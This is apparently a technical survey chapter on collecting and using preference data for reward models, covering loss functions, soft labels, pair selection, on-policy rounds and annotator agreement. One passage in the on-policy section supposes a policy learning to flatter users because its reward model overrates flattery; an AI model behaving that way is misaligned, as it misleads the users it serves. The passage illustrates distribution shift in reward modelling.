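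A ranking of nine completions yields 36 pairs, but these contain less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking automatically puts A above C, so that pair records no new decision. Eight comparisons between neighbours fix the whole order. There are 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 unrelated choices could carry 36. Mistakes also cluster, because an annotator who misreads one completion may get all eight of its pairs wrong.

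Ouyang and colleagues ran into this when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each completion could then contribute to $K-1$ separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss over them:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big).$$

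The network scores each of the nine completions once, and all 36 pairwise differences come from those nine scores. This saved computation, stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. As written, the formula also gives a prompt with nine completions the same total weight as a prompt with four. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons.

### Ties and soft labels

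The ordinary loss requires one completion in each pair to be marked as better. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to give similar completions the same rank, but dropped those ties before training. Teams often discard the detail in graded preferences too. Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), it then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded pairs with the other two.

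Throwing pairs away wastes paid work, while merging the levels treats a dangerous error and a slightly clumsy sentence as equally good reasons to prefer the other answer. Liu and colleagues propose to keep every level as a soft label $z$ between 0 and 1. A clear win for the first completion is 1, a slight win 0.75, and a tie 0.5. With $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

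The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = z$. Training on a tie therefore moves the two rewards closer together, and training on a slight win moves their difference towards 1.1, whether it starts above or below that value.

The method assumes that the labels average out to the share of people who prefer the first completion. To make that more likely, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. Annotators then have to estimate other people's preferences instead of stating their own, and it is not clear that people do this well.

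If the assumption holds, finer labels are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first completion. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If ties are allowed, the label could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 (a tie) with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit pure noise.

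They tested the idea with labels from a 27-billion-parameter gold reward model, which they used to train two small reward models. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse completion:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
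| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding the tie produced most of the gain. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all four kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy. The experiment also used generated labels that satisfied the assumption exactly, which labels from a group of annotators will not do.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Including ties slightly improved accuracy on held-out pairs, but the effect on RewardBench varied with no clear pattern. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every completion the same reward. The results are still fairly encouraging, because a dataset with 50% ties did about as well as one with no ties, despite having only half as many clear choices.

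An older approach changes the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability. The chance that the first completion wins becomes $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1} + \lambda e^{r_2})$, where $\lambda \geq 1$ sets how common ties are. With equal rewards and $\lambda = 2$, each completion has a one-third chance of winning, and a tie is equally likely. Liu and colleagues object that $\lambda$ needs tuning, that five levels would need two more such constants, and that policy training does not use the probability of a tie.

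### Strength as a margin or a weight

Strength can also enter the ordinary loss directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compare two ways of doing this, with a strength $m$ of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The first, which comes from Meta's Llama 2, subtracts $m$ as a margin inside the logistic function. The second is their own and multiplies the loss by $m$:

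$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{weighted loss} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is now the reward of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one. For a pair that annotators labelled "much better", the losses are:

| Predicted difference $\Delta$ | Ordinary | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
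| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With a margin, training keeps widening the difference between the rewards long after their order is right. At a difference of 3, the gradient still has a magnitude of 0.5, compared with 0.14 for the weighted loss. But the magnitude can never exceed 1 with a margin, however wrong the model is, while it can reach 3 with the weighted loss. Wang and colleagues worry that the high margin loss on correctly ordered pairs could move the model away from predictions it already gets right. The gradient from a correctly ordered pair only widens that pair's difference, so any harm would have to come through its effect on other pairs.

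The weighted loss is equivalent to including every "much better" pair in the dataset three times. Suppose that over many similar pairs, 60% of annotators strongly prefer the short answer and 40% slightly prefer the long one. The ordinary loss fits a 60% preference for the short answer, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. With weights of 0.6 × 3 and 0.4 × 1, the weighted loss fits an 82% preference, or a difference of 1.5. A developer may well want strong preferences to count for more, but the reward model then no longer predicts how often people choose each answer.

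Grading also reintroduces differences in personal scales, since some annotators will write "much better" where others write "slightly better". Wang and colleagues' guidelines limit this by tying the levels to facts about the answers. "Slightly better" is only for answers that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. If only one answer is correct, the label should be "much better".

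### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and choices lead to the same preferences. Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, wrote five completions for each of some 5,200 instructions. Annotators rated single completions, and in a separate task chose between two or called them equal. The researchers converted each pair of ratings into a choice, so that a completion rated 5 beats one rated 4, and compared it with the direct choice. The two matched in 40.6% of the 500 comparisons made by people and in 42% of the 42,000 made by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

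The paper describes this as a disagreement rate of about 60%, but most of it comes from ties. Adding up the entries in its results gives:

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings produce many ties because most completions get one of a few scores. If we leave out ties, ratings and choices agree on the winner 66% of the time for people and 62% for the model. This is still low, but some of the mismatch is probably ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth annotator's direct choices agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time. We cannot tell from the study how much of the mismatch comes from the format.

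The mismatched pairs tended to be closer in quality, and annotators' explanations suggest that the format can change what they pay attention to. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated each answer separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract includes an opposite case, so there may be no general rule about which format favours which quality.

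Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 completions. When people compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, random Alpaca completions won 33.9% of the time, completions picked by the ratings model 39.2%, and completions picked by the choices model 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model's gain was 5 points and the choices model's was 4.3, so the advantage of training on choices almost disappeared, or slightly reversed. A developer who tests only with comparisons could overestimate the advantage of training on them.

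### HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia wanted to compare training reward models on ratings with training them on preferences. To make the comparison fair, they used both kinds of label for the same completions, each collected for its own purpose. They started from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two completions each. Annotators first rated each completion on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a justification. They could reject both completions as invalid but could not choose a tie, because the team wanted them to look harder for small differences.

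For most pairs, three to five people gave a preference. The team kept the three most similar labels, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. It discarded the 10% of tasks on which even those three labels were more than two points apart. It also discarded the 22% of samples whose average came to zero, which made them ties even though each person had been forced to choose. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

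Preferences followed the ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference and the difference in helpfulness. Two features of the procedure help explain the apparent conflict with Bansal and colleagues' result. The same people rated both completions immediately before choosing between them, and averaging removed much of the noise. The preferences still added information beyond the ratings, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a consistent winner.

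The researchers trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Regression models learned to predict the ratings, and Bradley-Terry models learned from the preferences. A further group started as the helpfulness regression model and then trained on the preferences. The scores are percentages on RewardBench, where the overall figure is the average of four categories:

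| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
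| Regression, then ordinary | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Ratings and preferences worked about equally well, as long as the preference model used the strength of each preference. Combining ratings and preferences raised the score by 0.7 points over the best model trained on ratings alone. Extrapolating the weights in the direction the second training stage had moved them raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024. Models trained to write a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.4 or below.

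Two more experiments help explain the gain. When the second stage used preferences computed from the helpfulness ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than that of the regression model it started from. The gain therefore came from asking annotators to compare responses, not simply from a second round of training with a different loss. Reversing the order of the stages gave a score of 92.2. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the Bradley-Terry model's rewards ran from about −35 to 5, a bad starting point for predicting ratings between 0 and 4.

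The differences in the table are small, however. With 2,985 test items, a score near 93% has a standard error of roughly half a point. The team chose which of several saved versions to report for each setup by their scores on RewardBench itself, which inflates all the scores. In addition, 42 training prompts shared a run of at least seven words with a test prompt. The combined model scored 93.3 without them. The results are good evidence that neither format is far ahead, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking.

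The choice between regression and Bradley-Terry models may depend on how the scores will be used. The regression model's outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, and the annotation guidelines define what each number means, so a developer can filter data with a fixed threshold. The best Bradley-Terry model's rewards on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a completion with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

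### Combining kinds of feedback

Some newer reward models are designed to serve both uses with one set of scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each completion a probability for every whole-number rating on a scale. The chance that one completion beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. If the first is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4, and the second a 2 or a 3, the first wins 75% of the time and the two tie the other 25%.

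Training on pairs alone would push chosen completions towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, even when both are good. To anchor the scale, the researchers label some completions "good", "normal" or "bad" and train the model to score each within the matching part of it. Pairs without these labels can stay in the training data. The labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1 point across four model sizes. When the average also includes RewardBench, which the researchers leave out as contaminated, three of the four sizes did slightly worse with the labels. The main reason to add them is therefore that they produce scores a developer can interpret.

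*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) recommends collecting ratings, pairwise choices, larger comparisons and demonstrations together, because binary choices hide differences between people's views. In support, it cites *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), who trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons and corrections. Judgements about groups of similar situations generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in one swimming task.

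Those experiments used simulated robots and driving tasks, with feedback computed from a known reward. Metz and colleagues produced the ratings by dividing the range of rewards into ten equal bins, so every rating used the same scale. They also tested noisy ratings, but they drew the noise separately for each label, so the tests did not cover annotators who are consistently strict.

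## Choosing which completions to compare

Someone has to choose which two completions an annotator will compare. Thirty completions of one prompt make 435 possible pairs, and a labelling budget may cover only one of them. The choice affects how reliable the label is and how much a reward model can learn from it.

### From a prompt to the annotation queue

The developer first needs prompts that cover the policy's likely uses. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) built a Chinese preference dataset from 27,861 human-written instructions, organised into eight main categories with dozens of subcategories.

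Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) also select prompts for difficulty in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, an early attempt to describe the whole process. They have their own model and GPT-4 answer each prompt, then score both answers with an existing reward model. They keep the prompt only if GPT-4's answer scores higher by more than a set threshold, since otherwise their model has little left to learn from it.

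Next, the developer samples completions. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one token is four times as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is 16 times as likely at $T = 0.5$ and twice as likely at $T = 2$. At temperatures near zero, the model writes the same completion every time, which leaves nothing to compare. High temperatures produce more variety but also more mistakes.

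Samples from one model still share its habits and gaps in knowledge, so many developers use several models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used 30 open models from 12 families and told each one to focus on helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. *CodeScaler* (2026) gets variety from a single model by reusing programs the model wrote at different points in its reinforcement learning, as its skill improved.

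Simple rules can then remove duplicates and obvious failures. Wen and colleagues dropped completions that were abnormally long or had too many non-Chinese symbols, which also removed some good answers about mathematics and code. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 score completions from 1 to 5, then dropped pairs whose scores were equal or extremely different, such as 5 and 1. This removed nearly 60% of the pairs. Annotators rejected almost half of the rest, so only about 20% of the original pairs remained for training the reward model.

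A 65-billion-parameter reward model scored 71.4% on four preference benchmarks when trained on the 30,000 pairs that annotators had approved, and 70.4% when trained on the 54,000 pairs from before their review. This comparison tests the effect of the human review but not of dropping the obvious pairs, because Hu and colleagues did not train a model with those pairs left in.

### How far apart the completions should be

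Labels are unreliable when two completions are nearly equal in quality and predictable when one is far better. The Bradley-Terry model lets us calculate how informative a label is in each case.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the chance that the first completion wins. The derivative of the log-probability of the label with respect to $\Delta$ is $1-p$ if the first completion wins and $-p$ if it loses. The average square of this derivative is the Fisher information about $\Delta$:

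$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so about 25 labels on the lopsided pair give as much information about its reward gap as one label on the even pair gives about its own. Labels on even pairs are the most informative because the win rate is most sensitive to the gap there. If the gap grows by 0.1, the win rate rises by 2.5 percentage points at $p = 0.5$ but by only 0.1 points at $p = 0.99$. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection method on this idea and favours near-ties.

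A reward model, however, has to learn weights that apply to all pairs, not just the gap in one. Suppose that two completions differ in a single feature by an amount $d$, and each unit of the feature adds $w$ to the reward. The information about $w$ is $d^2 p(1-p)$. If the true $w$ is 1, we get:

| Feature difference $d$ | Chance that the better one wins | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
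|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The best pair for learning the feature's weight is one where the better completion wins 92% of the time. A pair where it wins 99% of the time is slightly more informative than one where it wins 73% of the time, because the completions differ much more in the feature. Two completions with the same amount of the feature are evenly matched, but comparing them provides no information about its weight.

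Completions that vary in several features can differ a lot and still be evenly matched. If one answer is much more accurate and the other much clearer, the label helps show whether annotators value accuracy or clarity more.

These calculations assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds at every gap. In practice, an annotator who sees no real difference in quality may pick the longer answer or the first one shown. Collecting more labels doesn't average out these biases, which affect near-ties the most.

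### Letting the reward model choose the pairs

In active selection, the reward model trained so far helps decide which pairs to label next. Shen and colleagues work in rounds:

1. They draw a fresh pool of 20,000 candidate pairs.
2. The current reward model, a small network with three hidden layers, processes each completion. The outputs of its last hidden layer are the features $\Phi$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.
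3. For each pair, they compute the feature difference $\delta = \Phi_1 - \Phi_2$ and the predicted chance $\hat p$ that the first completion wins.
4. They select a batch of between 125 and 1,000 pairs that together provide as much information as possible about the weights.
5. They collect the labels, retrain the whole network and start again.

To measure the information in a batch $C$, they add up the Fisher information from its pairs and take the determinant:

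$$\det\Big(\sum_{i \in C} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,\delta_i \delta_i^\top\Big).$$

Statisticians call the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the information matrix a D-optimal design. A larger determinant means that a smaller volume of possible weights is consistent with the labels. If every pair in the batch differs in the same direction, the determinant is zero, because the labels leave some combinations of weights undetermined.

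There are far too many possible batches to try them all. Shen and colleagues start with the whole pool and estimate how much the determinant would fall if they gave each pair slightly less weight. If $M$ is the total information in the pool, this is proportional to

$$\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\delta^\top M^{-1}\delta.$$

A shortcut is to score each pair separately and keep the pairs with the highest scores. The first factor in the score favours evenly matched completions, and the second favours completions that differ in ways few other candidates do. This shortcut can select two nearly identical pairs, even though the second pair adds little. Another version of the rule accounts for labels from earlier rounds.

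The researchers compared both D-optimal rules with random selection and five other rules, including picking the most evenly matched pairs and picking the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Across three language models and five repeated runs, the D-optimal rules produced better reward models from the same number of labels, and their results were more stable. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved their results further. All the labels came from gold reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules work when human labels are inconsistent.

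A weakness of picking the most even matches is that a prediction of 50% may mean either that the completions are equally good or that the reward model hasn't yet learned what separates them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a rule that distinguishes these cases by sampling many reward models that all fit the existing labels. The rule takes the uncertainty of their average prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of their individual predictions.

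If half the models give the first completion a 90% chance of being preferred and half give it 10%, the average prediction is 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty. Each model's own prediction has only 0.47 bits, so a label provides an expected 0.53 bits of information about which models are right. If every model predicts 50%, the label provides none. Zhou and Biyik tested their method on simulated control tasks, not on language.

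### When wider gaps work better

Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules on language-model data and found that the best ones chose pairs with large gaps in predicted reward. For each prompt, a group of small networks predicted the reward of all 30 completions and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. Each rule chose a pair using either this information or a fixed recipe, and a language model labeled the pair.

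The researchers then trained two models on each resulting dataset. One was a new reward model, which they tested on *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to RewardBench. The other was a policy trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), with no separate reward model. The table gives the improvement in percentage points over starting scores of 29.0 for the reward model and 50.6 for the policy:

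| Pair selected for each prompt | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two completions likely to be the best | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Likely best and likely worst | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Same strong and weak model every time | 10.0 | 13.7 |

The researchers treat differences under 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for policies as noise. Trying to pair the two best completions did worse than choosing pairs at random, because it often matched two strong answers that were hard to tell apart. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome had no clear advantage over random selection for reward models and was worse for policies.

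This doesn't necessarily contradict the Fisher information argument, since completions that are far apart in quality usually differ in many features too. The source of the labels may also matter. The judge rated each completion from 1 to 5 on four criteria and averaged the ratings, so a one-point difference on one criterion could decide a close comparison.

Active selection saved many more labels for policies than for reward models. In DPO training, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with the two new large-gap rules were enough to beat 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match a full dataset built without active selection. In both cases, the developer still has to generate completions from 30 models.

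The gap in quality between two completions can also be too wide. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score completions from 0 to 9 and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the resulting pairs with DPO. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 worked best, with an average benchmark score 1.29 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.42 points higher than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. With the same mix of gaps, pairs whose chosen completion scored 8 or more also beat those whose chosen completion scored 6 or less, by 9.35 points.

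He and colleagues also got better results from prompts on which different models' scores varied little. Selecting prompts this way gave results 2.2 points higher than selecting prompts that language models had rated as high quality. Such prompts can still provide pairs with a clear gap. For example, scores of 7, 7, 8, 9 and 9 have a variance of only 0.8 but include four pairs that differ by 2.

They then combined their findings one at a time, using 14,000 pairs throughout:

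| Cumulative change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, labelled by direct comparison | 40.37 |
| Score each completion separately | 42.15 |
| Use moderate gaps | 42.60 |
| Use higher-scoring completions | 43.96 |
| Mix the policy's own completions with others | 44.61 |
| Use prompts with low score variance | 45.68 |

The total gain is 5.3 points, and the largest single step came from how the language model labelled the completions. Giving the labelling model more elaborate instructions did not help. In a separate test with 30,000 pairs, scoring completions one at a time gave 43.45, while comparing them under detailed guidelines with explanations gave 40.33.

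These results are about DPO, and some may not apply to reward models. DPO directly changes how likely the policy is to produce the completions in the data, so it can harm the policy if the preferred completions are poor. A reward model only scores completions, and it has to score bad ones accurately as well as good ones.

### On-policy data and repeated rounds

A reward model is trained on one set of completions and then used to score others. Suppose the first comparisons teach it that polite replies are better than rude ones, and policy training then makes every reply polite. The new replies differ mainly in other ways, perhaps in how much they flatter the user, and the first comparisons contain little evidence about which of the new replies people prefer. If the reward model overrates flattery, the policy will produce more of it.

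On-policy data, sampled from the policy or a close predecessor, reduce this mismatch. But training changes the policy, so the data gradually go out of date. Developers therefore collect preferences in rounds, each time with completions from the latest policy. Lambert reports that Llama 2's data collection had 14 stages, and that suppliers usually deliver preference data in weekly batches. A team that isn't ready to use each batch may pay for comparisons between completions from a model it no longer wants.

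Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented", but cites *RewardBench 2* in support. *RewardBench 2* compared reward models' accuracy across several domains with their performance in best-of-n sampling and PPO training. Accuracy predicted best-of-n performance well, but it was necessary and not sufficient for good PPO results, which also depended on the training set-up. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to reproduce a successful reward model's recipe in their own workflow instead of just downloading the model. One likely reason accuracy is a weaker guide for PPO is that PPO keeps moving the policy away from the completions the reward model has seen, while best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged.

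He and colleagues compared sources of completions more directly, again with DPO. Pairing one of the policy's own completions with one from another model worked best, beating pairs from only other models by 1.38 points and pairs from only the policy by 2.56. More on-policy data was therefore not always better.

The scores also depended on which source wrote the chosen completions. When they came from a mix of sources, the average score on three benchmarks was 29.39. It fell to 23.37 when the policy had written every chosen completion, and to 15.88 when the policy had written every rejected one. He et al. suspect that the policy learned to recognise the style of one source instead of the qualities that make an answer good. When the policy had written every rejected completion, DPO also directly taught it to avoid its own way of writing.

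There are several ways to block such shortcuts:

- Wen and colleagues balance length by discarding pairs until the chosen completion is longer in half of them and shorter in the other half.
- One dataset used by *RightDiff* (2026) pairs working programs with versions that contain deliberate bugs, after removing giveaways such as error comments.
- *CodeScaler* includes rejected programs that solve a different problem, so a reward model cannot do well by looking at the code and ignoring the prompt.

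### Pairs from weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can improve by learning the difference between two completions, even if it can already write better ones than either. This would mean that preference data doesn't have to come from the policy or from something stronger.

They first tested this with a simple goal, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Their starting model wrote 5.9 on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned to increase the number of headings, even beyond the three in the preferred answers.

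In a more realistic test, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs of completions from two smaller Qwen models. The 3-billion-parameter model's completion was always marked as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected, without anyone judging them. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. Training on these pairs raised the larger model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training instead on the established Tülu 3 dataset, which uses much stronger models and GPT-4o labels, raised the average to 63.0.

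Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average gap in quality grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse, even though the larger model's answers were better on average. The quality of the chosen completions mattered up to roughly the policy's own level and made little difference beyond it.

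This recipe works well for training a policy with DPO but transfers poorly to reward models. The last row of Melikidze and colleagues' table shows a version that always pairs completions from Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. It produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model, with a gain of 10.0 points against 27.8 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the lack of variety in the data. A reward model can fit such pairs just by learning to tell the two Qwen models apart, which doesn't help it compare completions from other sources.

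### Curating existing pairs

Developers can also choose from pairs that others have already labelled. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs. Human annotators and language models following their guidance curated 26 million of these pairs in two stages. The researchers trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on this data. The largest ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks they used, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best previous 70-billion-parameter model on average.

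*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives pairs different weights in training instead of keeping or discarding them. It treats reward models as a natural use for this approach because preference data come from many sources and the labels are often unreliable.

*RightDiff* returns to selecting close calls, but measures closeness by the reward model's mistakes. From a pool of about 109,000 pairs, it uses 50,000 for supervised training and 5,000 "boundary" pairs for reinforcement learning. On each boundary pair, the model agreed with the label in two to six of eight attempts. This selection keeps pairs that the model nearly always gets right out of reinforcement learning. But when the model disagrees with a label six times out of eight, the count alone can't establish whether the pair is difficult or the label is wrong.

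## Annotators: cost, disagreement and bias

Human annotators follow a developer's instructions with varying accuracy. How the developer recruits, trains and checks them affects the price and meaning of each label.

### Buying comparisons

A developer can hire annotators directly or buy labels from a vendor that recruits and manages annotators. Lambert describes a small vendor contract worth about $500,000. This figure reflects one practitioner's experience, and he says larger contracts vary a lot.

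The developer and the vendor first agree on written instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. The vendor then delivers data every week for about six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks for calibration, narrowing down what it wants annotators to judge and how. It will probably discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

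Discarding labels makes the rest more expensive. If a developer rejects a third of the labels it buys, each usable label costs 1.5 times the contract price. If it also wants three annotators per pair, each usable pair costs 4.5 times the contract price of one label.

Vendors have a limited supply of annotators, so they favour large or well-known customers and schedule mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. Lambert writes that some vendors have delivered the promised data only after customers threatened legal or financial action. He thinks labs probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that they never use in a final model.

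Developers usually keep their instructions to annotators private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy, linked in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, after 2022, developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them.

The early projects chose annotators in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates a screening test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues favoured crowdworkers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, guessing that they would also be better judges. Ziegler and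 colleagues sent written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own to the vendor Scale AI.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Nvidia, describes in unusual detail the collection of 40,476 pairs, with completions from 17 language models. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and each supplied only about 19 of the final labels on average. InstructGPT had relied on about 40 contractors, who could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

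Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed experience as software engineers, and language annotators had to be fluent. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They could use a search engine but not a language model.

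As in HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rate both completions before choosing between them. They also justify each helpfulness rating in 2 to 10 sentences. When choosing, they prioritize helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. The guidelines illustrate correctness with a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one whose only mistake is naming England, because the user asked who won.

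Annotators also flag unsuitable tasks, which then go unrated. These include any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset has no human judgements about some of the questions where a bad answer could do the most harm.

The two vendors' annotators used the preference scale differently. Scale AI's labels clustered around "better", while Translated's annotators chose "slightly better" more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. Either way, Scale AI's pairs will count for more if a developer weights the loss by preference strength.

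### How often annotators agree

The simplest check on labels is to have two people judge the same pair and count how often they make the same choice.

| Study | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% |
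| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group, hired without screening | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |

These rates can't be used to rank the projects, because agreement depends on how similar the completions are as well as on who judges them. Still, it is striking that the unscreened group agreed more often than the screened one.

Recent studies often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

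$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

With two equally common choices, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. For graded preferences, researchers use a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports only 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each.

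Much of the contrast probably comes from filtering. Wang and colleagues filtered the labels as they had for HelpSteer2-Preference, keeping only the three most similar for each pair. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first completion, the procedure keeps −2, −2 and −1. The final label then favours the first completion and doesn't reflect the two annotators who preferred the second. Zhang and colleagues kept every annotator's label, but for HelpSteer2 they inferred preferences from differences between ratings, so the comparison isn't exact.

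### What an agreement rate implies

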